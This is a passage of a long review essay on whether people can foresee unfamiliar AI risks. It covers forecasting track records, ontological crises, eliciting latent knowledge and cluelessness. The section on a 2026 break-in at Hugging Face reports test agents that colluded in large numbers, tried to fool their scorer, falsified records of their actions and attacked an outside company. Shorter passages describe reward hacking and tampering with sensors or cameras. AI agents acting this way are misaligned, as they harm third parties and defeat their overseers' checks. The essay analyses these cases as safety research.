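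Much of the difference between studies may come from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology that arrived early as a success, and didn't require wide adoption. They compare their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which the predicted date could be off by at most 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. Only 14% of forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead met this standard.

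Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people did when they weren't famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb found about a third of their nonfiction and graded each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also graded difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with ambiguous ones left out:

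| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Hit rate | Hit rate at difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The last column comes closer than anything else in these studies to testing whether people can foresee something unlike what they know. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. Like the early forecasters of television, he described the device by what it would do.

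In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted their own fields no better than other people did, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to describe an AI catastrophe by its results and leave the means open. But the effects in Wise's study came from millions of people using a technology for their own purposes, and a single capable agent pursuing one goal might be easier to predict.

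### Why the hit rates are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in studies like these and found few. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few had a strong incentive to be accurate. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so nobody can tell whether a 45% hit rate is impressive or could have been matched by a poll of educated people. The data needed to check a forecast can also be missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it counted people aged 15 and over.

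Vagueness matters most when forecasters lack a concept for what they are predicting. In 1964 forecasters predicted a "central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. People describing something that has no name yet will often be vague in this way. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but may exclude forecasts in which someone was trying to express a new concept.

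Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared unpredicted, and call this perhaps "a far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of grading. A study could count them by asking historians to list a period's most important developments without seeing the forecasts, then sorting the ones the forecasters left out. Organisations could prepare for such a study now by asking people for open-ended lists of what might go wrong with AI and storing them for outsiders to check in ten years.

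### Theories nobody had thought of

The history of science contains better evidence about omissions. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford notes that scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if the true theory is among those they considered. He argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked alternatives, because their successors accepted theories that they had never considered, even though the evidence available earlier supported those theories about as well as the ones accepted at the time.

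One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin suggested that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. On this view, the parent's features cause the child's. Darwin does not seem to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material, although nothing he knew ruled this out. Stanford finds similar gaps in the work of later biologists, and concludes that many of today's fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has conceived of.

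The main reply is that science has changed since Darwin's time. There are far more scientists, with better instruments and more ways to criticise one another, so a community today may find alternatives that one person would have missed. Stanford answers that modern science may be worse at finding radical alternatives, because researchers depend on grants and their colleagues' approval, which favour work close to accepted theories. Both claims are plausible but hard to test without knowing which alternatives remain.

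Another reply is that much of an old theory often survives its replacement. Newton had no concept of curved space, but engineers still use his equations to send probes to other planets. This suggests that a forecaster without the right concepts can still make accurate predictions within the range where people have tested the ones she has. This reply doesn't help much outside that range, where a superintelligence would probably take us.

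Stanford's argument applies to any claim that an AI system is safe because its developers have ruled out every way it could cause harm. They may have done each piece of the work well and still have missed a possibility they never thought of. A missed possibility could also be a good one, such as a survival story that no one has listed.

### Forecasts about AI

The errors in recent AI forecasts have mostly been about speed. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind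 reached that standard in July 2025.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI development stage by stage, beginning with unreliable agents in mid-2025. When Kokotajlo's group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in early 2026, it found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the others were on schedule.

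The experts predicted slower progress than occurred and the scenario predicted faster progress, but both named the right kinds of development. The tournament could hardly have revealed a missing concept, because someone has to name an event before asking people for its probability. A scenario gives more information about missing concepts, since readers can compare it with later events and look for what it left out. They can do the same with lists of AI risks after a serious incident.

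### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to find out how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

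OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which each had to obtain hidden data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained this way. Hundreds therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks these agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

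Earlier lists of AI risks included much of this. "Reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, was a standard topic by 2016. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without permission, but could not make them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. Another summary, BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, mentions the risk that agents will collude, with one planting bugs for others to exploit.

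| What the agents did | Had earlier lists named it? | What forecasters would have had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to fool the scorer | Yes, as reward hacking | Nothing |
| Acted outside the limits of the test | Yes, as rogue behaviour | The date and scale |
| Worked together without permission | Yes, as collusion | The number of agents |
| Falsified records of their own actions | Yes, as deception | The method |
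| Ruined their own chances to help the group | Apparently not | A combination of familiar ideas |
| Attacked an outside company to study a scorer | Apparently not | A combination of familiar ideas |

The word "apparently" is needed because someone may have described these things where few people would read about them. The sacrifices are the most striking omission. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others. Other agents recruited volunteers by pressing those that had little time left. Nobody would expect this from a list based on the assumption that each agent tries to maximise its own score.

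In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. According to Platformer, the investigation changed her picture of the attack: there were more agents and message boards than people had known, and agents volunteered to end their runs early for the benefit of others. The first two changes concern numbers, and the third is a behaviour that we can describe in ordinary language. Platformer also reports that several scenarios Cotra discussed publicly three years earlier with Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, have since come true.

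The agents also developed vocabulary of their own. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer illegitimately, because they expected the scorer to find this in the record and disqualify it. The term was unfamiliar, but METR could express its meaning in a sentence. METR also made the kind of mistake that Hewitt and colleagues warn about. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and this familiar meaning fitted well enough that they didn't question it. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

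Safety researchers in 2025 already had the concepts needed to describe every feature in the table. The incident is therefore evidence that people can name many dangers from today's systems in advance but still underestimate how soon they will arrive and how they will combine. It is weaker evidence about whether the agents did anything that humans would struggle to describe, because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its datasets lacked a small part of the communication. The seven questions METR agreed on with OpenAI also did not include whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

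### Limits of the record

Researchers can score only the forecasts that were written down, published and preserved. Forecasts that made no sense to anyone at the time were probably less likely to make it through each of these steps. Kott and Perconti also needed sources that gave a date and technical details, and writers who can supply these are usually extending something they already understand. The hit rates are therefore better evidence about forecasts on familiar subjects than about forecasts on strange ones.

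People who classify what forecasters missed also use the concepts of their own time. Suppose a panel in 1970 had listed everything important that forecasts from 1935 left out. It would not have listed the danger to the ozone layer from gases already on sale in 1935, because nobody knew about that danger until 1974. Panels today presumably overlook things in the same way, so any count of missing concepts will probably be too low.

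Most importantly, the older studies contain no case in which the changes came from an agent more capable than the forecasters. People invented all the technologies that Albright's panel and the Army scientists judged, for purposes that other people could understand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to such a case, since they worked together in large numbers for days without permission. But they were trying to succeed on a test that people had designed, and METR found that they had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when its period of study ended.

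## Carrying goals and values across a change of concepts

Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on what people value, and they understand what they value through concepts that a more capable AI may not share. Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that this would make even a superintelligence that followed our instructions hard to instruct. It would have options that no human could have thought of, so no human can give an example of one. Conitzer therefore uses an analogy, with ants in our position and humans in the AI's. In seven fictional memoirs, humans serve the ants by doing what the ants would want in the ants' own terms.

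### Humans who serve ants

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, and never look beyond these tasks. In some of the later ones they have more freedom, but a disease still destroys many colonies:

| What the humans may do | Similar approach to AI | What happens when disease comes |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out familiar tasks | An AI that does only the tasks people give it | Nobody knows what is wrong |
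| Study anything, but act as before | Training an AI on human demonstrations | They identify a fungus and go on building bridges |
| Study anything, but only inform the ants | An AI that only answers questions | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Study anything, but take only actions that ants recognise | Limiting an AI to actions people understand | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |

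In another memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near an ant colony, and they are free to pursue this reward. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the ants, and spear them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but they have designed the process to maximize their average satisfaction. The humans are like an AI that earns its reward in a way its designers would hate. People could have foreseen the problem in the usual stories of this kind, such as the paperclip maker, but the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

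In the sixth memoir, the Ant Hill is sacred. The humans may do anything except change it or the rest of the ants' surroundings. They stand for an AI that must leave certain things alone and is otherwise free. The humans fill Mars with laboratories, expand through the galaxy, and work on steering the Earth to safety as the sun ages, all to protect the ants. Conitzer grants that some people might accept this outcome. But the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, which the rule forbids. It's also unclear whether anyone could neatly separate what is sacred from everything else.

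The last memoir comes from an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council long ago gave up discussing such things with the ants and now interprets their behaviour. The Council represents an AI that is uncertain about human preferences and tries to learn them by observing people. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to what ants would want if they understood relativity, because an ant that could understand it would be a very different creature. If the Council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting more on its own view of what is good than on anything the ants want.

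Conitzer also asks why talented researchers work on methods that fail in these stories, and suggests that they may have another kind of AI in mind:

- AI may end up only slightly more intelligent than us, so people could still follow its reasoning with effort and help. Conitzer is sceptical, because humans appeared too recently to be near a limit, and quantum physics already seems close to the edge of what we can grasp.
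- AI may be vastly superior only in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and still be able to kill us all. He finds this more realistic.
- AI may imitate people with little real understanding, but well enough to be dangerous.
- AI may not be superintelligent itself but be able to build a system that is.
- AI may surpass us intellectually without any access to what it is like to be human, in which case people would still have something to teach it.

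The analogy also assumes that some outcomes are inexpressible. Researchers' findings about machine concepts so far mostly concern ideas that people could learn with effort, and the memoirs are too pessimistic about those. Someone who could only answer questions could have told a town in 1700 to boil its drinking water. Unlike ants, the townspeople could have taken this advice, and they would have benefited from it long before they understood why.

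### Translating a goal into a new model

Unlike the ants, a learning machine may change its concepts. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the model of the world in which its goal was defined. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Ontological Crisis* compares this to a believer losing faith in God and having to reconstruct her preferences. According to the entry, an AI that kept pursuing its old goals could in the worst case threaten humanity's existence. It could also reinterpret them in a harmful way that nobody noticed in time.

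De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Its designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, not just the agent's sensor readings, and the agent might manipulate those readings, for example by warming the thermometer while leaving the room cold.

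His alternative is to translate the goal from the old model to the new one. In his example, an agent believes that its corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell has a value of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with probabilities. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that it matches:

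U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

The sum runs over every old state r. To choose φ, de Blanc also needs a second map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. He chooses both maps to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ describe where action x leads in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ describe what the agent sees in each state. D measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is 0 when they are the same. For the first term, the agent takes a state in the new corridor, translates it into the old one, predicts the effect of a step there, and translates the result back. The term is small if this roundabout prediction agrees with the one that the new model makes directly. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in the second and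 fourth terms, but the text describes this version.)

A simple program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave the matches below. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the same map to an agent whose goal was to stand in the old third cell.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old third cell |
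|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, reaching the third cell, the map sends the agent to the cell beside the right end. The old third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the new corridor these are different cells. The models include the cells' positions but not the programmer's reason for choosing one, so the map is wrong if she wanted the agent two steps from the left end, perhaps because there was a socket there.

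The averages can also mislead. The patient on the ventilator is a little like the new third cell, since her condition partly matches what people in 1700 called "alive" and partly what they called "dead". A map that matched her half to each would give her survival half the value of anyone else's. Hardly anyone thinks this is right, and the disagreement about her is mostly over whether she is alive or dead.

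De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also picks the best map available, even if that map is very poor, so an agent with a radically new model might act confidently on a meaningless translation.

### What to do for someone who cares about ghosts

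People's values can turn out to refer to things that don't exist in the same way. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Ghosts don't exist, but this person wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

Wentworth argues that we infer most of what we value rather than observe it. We infer trees, other people and their moods from the light that reaches our eyes. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. A stranger's happiness is a latent variable, and so is a ghost's happiness in this woman's model of the world. An AI that uses her model will make bad predictions, because the model is wrong about what exists, but a better model may not include what she cares about. Defining a catastrophe as a loss of expected value doesn't avoid this difficulty, because somebody still has to say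 what has value.

It may seem that there is no problem here, because nobody needs to worry about the moods of ghosts that don't exist. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, therefore makes the example harder. Suppose the woman's whole morality is about pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors, and this is how she explains why she should be honest, work hard and not murder her relatives. When she learns that there are no ghosts, she could react in several ways:

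- She could keep her values and give up only the explanation.
- She could give up every value she had explained by ghosts, and keep what was left, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- She could try to work out which values she would have had anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI might be able to predict her reaction, but in Demski's version this isn't enough, because she doesn't trust her first reaction and would want to think it through, probably with philosophical help.

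A sceptic can reply that few people are like this. Most of the woman's reasons for protecting her family probably have nothing to do with ghosts, and if she burns incense for the ghosts, she may also do it because she likes the smell. This reply seems right about ghosts, and many people have lost their faith without becoming dishonest. It is less reassuring about concepts such as "person" and "choice", because nearly all our values would be affected if those broke down.

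#### Keeping the old concept

An AI could keep the old concept and serve it as well as it can, as the humans do with the Ant Hill. People could then check its work in their own terms. But if the concept refers to nothing, the result depends on how the goal happens to be worded. If the woman wants no ghost to be unhappy, every world without ghosts satisfies her goal perfectly. If she wants as many happy ghosts as possible, every such world scores zero. Either way, an AI with only this goal would have no reason to prefer a world where her family was safe.

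#### Translating to the nearest new one

De Blanc's agent instead moves to the nearest concept in its new model. This lets an AI use everything it knows, and it should work well when the old concept was roughly right. Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that agreed with these psychologists could still help by weakening the links between those problems, but it would go badly wrong if it took its goal to be convincing people that their depression was cured.

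Translation is riskier when nothing in the new model is a close match. For ghosts, the nearest thing might be people's memories of their ancestors, so an AI that wanted ghosts to be happy might start editing those memories. Demski would rather have an AI that fails gracefully in such cases than one that sticks with the best translation. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), discusses the problem alongside older ones about scientific theories. These include multiple realisability, where many physical arrangements fit a single higher-level concept, and incommensurability, where two theories share no terms in which they can be compared.

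Demski proposes judging the AI's model by our own standards of accuracy. Suppose a psychiatrist has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. You might trust her more than yourself to judge how depressed you are, even though your idea of depression is cruder than hers. You can defer to her without understanding her theory, but you need some way of recognising her expertise, and part of the evidence for it is that patients feel better. An AI that changed something no patient could feel would be harder to check.

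#### Deferring to what we would want

Another option is for the AI to do what we would want if we understood more. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Demski summarizes as the views we would hold if we were more intelligent, knew more, and had spent more time growing up together. Its main attraction is that it leaves room for moral progress. The forecaster of 1700 listed the freedom to deny God in print as a danger, so an AI that served her values as they stood would have kept us from having that freedom.

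The Council's difficulties apply here too. A woman who came to understand everything might differ so much from her earlier self that it's unclear why her later wishes should bind that earlier self. Those wishes may also depend on the order in which she learns things. Nor can anyone infer her values from her behaviour. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, and that looking for the simplest doesn't pick out the right one. A man who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may be a good player who wants to lose. An AI that was still uncertain about people's values might also have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

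Defenders can answer that humans, unlike ants, often come to understand more, and can say along the way whether they still endorse the direction of change. Conitzer mentions a long period of reflection, before anyone builds a superintelligence, as one hope for reasonably good solutions. Such a period would help with unfamiliar outcomes, but not with outcomes that humans could never understand.

#### Relying on moral facts

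According to moral realism, some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks. If so, an AI could look for the moral facts directly, without depending on our concepts. Conitzer notes that the AI would be more likely than we are to find them. But there may be no such facts, and we might dislike them if there were. In his example, the right thing for the AI to do is to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards.

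If natural selection shaped our moral judgments because they helped our ancestors reproduce, those judgments may be poor evidence of moral facts, and an AI that learned from them would start with the same errors. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide alignment into a normative problem, about which values to give AI systems, and a technical problem. Knowing the moral facts could solve only the normative problem, because an AI might know what was right and still do something else.

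Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may require solving every problem in philosophy. He adds that when computer scientists can't solve a problem efficiently, they often find methods that work reasonably well anyway. One such method would be for an AI to act when several sensible translations of a goal agree and to ask people when they don't. The translations would agree for most everyday requests. When they didn't, people would have to understand the question and be able to trust what the AI told them about the facts.

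### Reading an AI's answers in our terms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the problem of getting trustworthy answers from an AI system "eliciting latent knowledge". Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of them, a thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place, then take the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. ARC wants to add a component, the reporter, that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

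People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator finds the diamond in the AI's model and reports its location in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when the answer matters most.

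Ontology identification is the part of this problem that involves finding what in the AI's model corresponds to human concepts such as "diamond". This would be fairly easy if the model listed what was at every point in space, because we could search the list. But the model might instead predict how society behaves using principles that don't involve individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy models whose workings nobody would recognise as concepts at all.

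They look for solutions by playing a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a case where it would fail:

| Proposal | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| People stage tampering that fools other people, then label it correctly | The reporter reasons as well as humans could, but misses tampering that uses physics unknown to them |
| AI assistants teach people more science | Training the AI takes far less computation than explaining what it has learned |
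| People adopt the AI's own model | Nothing in the model stands for a diamond |
| Training favours simple reporters | The model is so large that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Training favours reporters that use only the early steps of the prediction | The early steps already show that people will notice nothing, but not whether the theft will happen |

The breaker wins by describing any possible failure, however unlikely, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. The table therefore doesn't show that these proposals would fail for real systems. If capable models share most of our concepts, a simple reporter might be good enough.

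Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to questions with clear answers. A perfect reporter could tell us that the diamond is gone or that a patient's brain has stopped working, but not whether the patient is dead, or what to do for someone who had lived by the wishes of ghosts.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to see clearly why the problem was hard. Soon afterwards it held a prize competition that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its research then moved towards the inner workings of neural networks. In late 2025 MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, described ARC as working on a systematic way to explain mechanistically why networks behave as they do. Some people who know the approach well have doubted it. In April and May 2025 David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, published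 a series of posts on obstacles in its agenda, listed in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center*, including one on finding explanations and another on estimating low probabilities.

In 2026 *Returning to ARC*, a post by the returning executive director of the Alignment Research Center, called the agenda "an ambitious bet". The plan is to find explanations of a network's behaviour and then use them to detect and correct misalignment. The center's recent posts are about an earlier step, estimating the outputs of networks with random connections, and the center has started a public contest to improve its methods. These networks are untrained, so the work is still a long way from finding a diamond in a trained system's model of the world.

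Other researchers are experimenting with existing language models. A summary from MATS presents one such project as a step towards eliciting secret knowledge from them. When researchers plant the secret themselves, they already have words for it, so success shows that they can uncover something a model conceals, but not that they could interpret something for which people have no concept.

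## Choosing between actions under unawareness

Someone can be sure of her values and still not know what to do, because the most important effects of her choice may be ones she has never thought of. DiGiovanni argues that anyone who cares equally about everybody, wherever and whenever they live, therefore has no justified preference between any two actions, including when one of them is work on AI risk. He addresses effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of them work on AI because they expect this to have the best consequences overall.

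### The argument and its premises

DiGiovanni set out the argument in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it with three premises in June 2026. The argument applies only to preferences that are based on an impartial comparison of consequences.

- Normative premise: to justify preferring action A to action B, it is not enough that A seems the right sort of thing to do. A person must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences of both actions, would give A the higher expected value.
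- Conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect that her idealised self would rank A above B, below it or level with it. She should not make up a precise expected value, and she should not force herself to make a best guess either.
- Empirical premise: because of unawareness, our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

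If all three are true, everyone is clueless about which actions have the better total consequences. This is different from the actions being equally good. If two charities were exactly equal, an extra pound for one of them would make it the better choice, but someone who is clueless about which is better would still be clueless after the pound was added.

In DiGiovanni's view, cluelessness does not imply that nothing matters, because a clueless person can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on the total consequences.

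### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves had already divided cluelessness into two kinds in 2016. If a man holds a door open for a stranger, the two-second delay may change which child she later conceives, and that child may become a great doctor or a tyrant. But each such outcome is just as likely if he lets the door close. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks the man can ignore it.

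Complex cluelessness is harder to ignore than simple cluelessness. Greaves defines it as a situation where we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better, and other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, mosquito nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population and so affects wages, schools and the environment. Some of these later effects are probably good and others bad.

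Unawareness may cause complex cluelessness, but each can occur without the other. A demographer could describe the possible effects of mosquito nets in detail and still not know how to weigh them. A cook who has never heard of some rare toxin is unaware of a possibility, but she is not clueless about whether to serve dinner. DiGiovanni's argument needs the stronger claim that unawareness leaves us clueless whenever we try to consider every consequence.

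### When a range gives a verdict

Suppose that action A beats action B by 10 on the effects we can foresee. If the unforeseen effects could change A's advantage by anything from −30 to +40, its total advantage lies between −20 and +50, so we can't tell which action is better. If they could change it only by between −5 and +5, the total lies between 5 and 15, and A is better. To choose A, we only have to show that the unforeseen effects can't outweigh the 10, not that they are zero.

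The ends of these ranges are expected values, which are already averages. Under ordinary uncertainty she would give a probability to each possible size of the unforeseen effects and calculate one average. If every size from −30 to +40 were equally likely, the average would be +5, and A would be ahead by 15. With imprecise probabilities, she has a set of distributions, P, none of which her evidence singles out, and each produces its own average. DiGiovanni compares actions by a rule known as maximality:

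A is better than B if and only if E_p(A) > E_p(B) for every p in P

E_p is the expected value under the distribution p. If A does better under some distributions and B under others, the actions are incomparable.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the rule to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they have harmful aims. He sorts futures by whose values become permanent. The table shows one of his comparisons, in which only the value of a future under benevolent humans changes:

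| Whose values become permanent | Effect of the research on the probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have disempowered humans | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other future | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

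The first total is −0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0058. DiGiovanni admits that he made the numbers up, and considers this the point of the example, because nobody has evidence for more exact ones. In another comparison, he changes the sign by supposing that the research raises the chance of an AI takeover, as it might by making companies complacent.

However, on the second estimate, a future under AI systems that disempowered us is more than three times as good as one under benevolent humans. Many readers will think no reasonable range includes that estimate. DiGiovanni would answer that both categories are very coarse. For example, humans might make their values permanent after little reflection, and the AI systems might reflect more or be more cooperative.

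### What justifies the range

Most of the disagreement is about how wide the range should be. DiGiovanni argues for a wide one partly because the possibilities we have thought of are a biased sample. People who like to act may more easily think of ways acting would help, and cautious people of ways it would do harm. What we think of also depends on what we happen to read and whom we happen to talk to. So even if most of the effects on our list favour A, we can't assume that the missing ones do too, and we don't know the size or direction of the bias.

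Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help much either. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and each still contains futures that differ enormously in value. Anyone estimating a category's value would have to picture particular futures in it, and would leave others out.

Greaves and MacAskill think the range is narrower. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly underestimates how such efforts could backfire.

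He does accept narrow ranges in everyday life. In his view, people can trust their judgment if they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A surgeon choosing between two standard operations meets both conditions if the goal is the patient's recovery. Nobody meets either condition when judging the total consequences of an action, because these include its effects on societies transformed by superintelligence.

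A wide range can be criticized as arbitrary, just as a precise number can, because someone has to choose −30 rather than −5 as its lower end. DiGiovanni replies that the model is only the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. This is reasonable, but it means that a range deserves as much questioning as a precise number. Anyone who proposes a range should describe, at least roughly, what would have to be true for each end to be right. If they can do this plausibly for +40 but not for −30, they have some reason to move the lower end.

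### Do the unforeseen effects cancel out?

If the unforeseen effects cancelled out, the person in the example could ignore them and choose A. MacAskill thinks this holds for an action's effects on who will be born over the coming millennia. Any action may do great harm through these effects, but he thinks the chance of doing even more good than expected cancels out the chance of harm.

This works for the man holding the door, but DiGiovanni replies that in general, not knowing whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly. Each effect we discover is also evidence about the ones we haven't. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems realises that her campaign could help a hostile AI win public sympathy and take over. She now has a reason to be more pessimistic about whatever else she has missed, but it is very unclear how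 much more.

A decision-maker who discovers a new danger could count it among the foreseen effects and assume that the effects she still hasn't foreseen balance out. That assumption is safest when no discoveries have pointed either way, and harder to defend after a long history of surprises. If nine of her last ten discoveries had been bad news, for example, it would be strange to expect good and bad news equally from the rest.

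### Is a best guess better than chance?

Lewis argues that people who forecast difficult political events do better than chance, and that judging which actions tend to be better involves similar thinking, so our guesses about actions should also be worth something. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that our guesses about total consequences tend to be right. He considers the success of short-term forecasters weak evidence that they are, but he counts the biases in which possibilities we think of as evidence against it. He sees no principled way to weigh one against the other.

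Someone can also be right more often than wrong and still lose on average. Suppose her guess about which action is better is right 51% of the time. If she gains 10 when she is right and loses 12 when she is wrong, her average result is 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 12 = −0.78. To rely on her guesses, she would need to know that her mistakes aren't systematically larger than her successes, but nobody has scored guesses about the most important effects.

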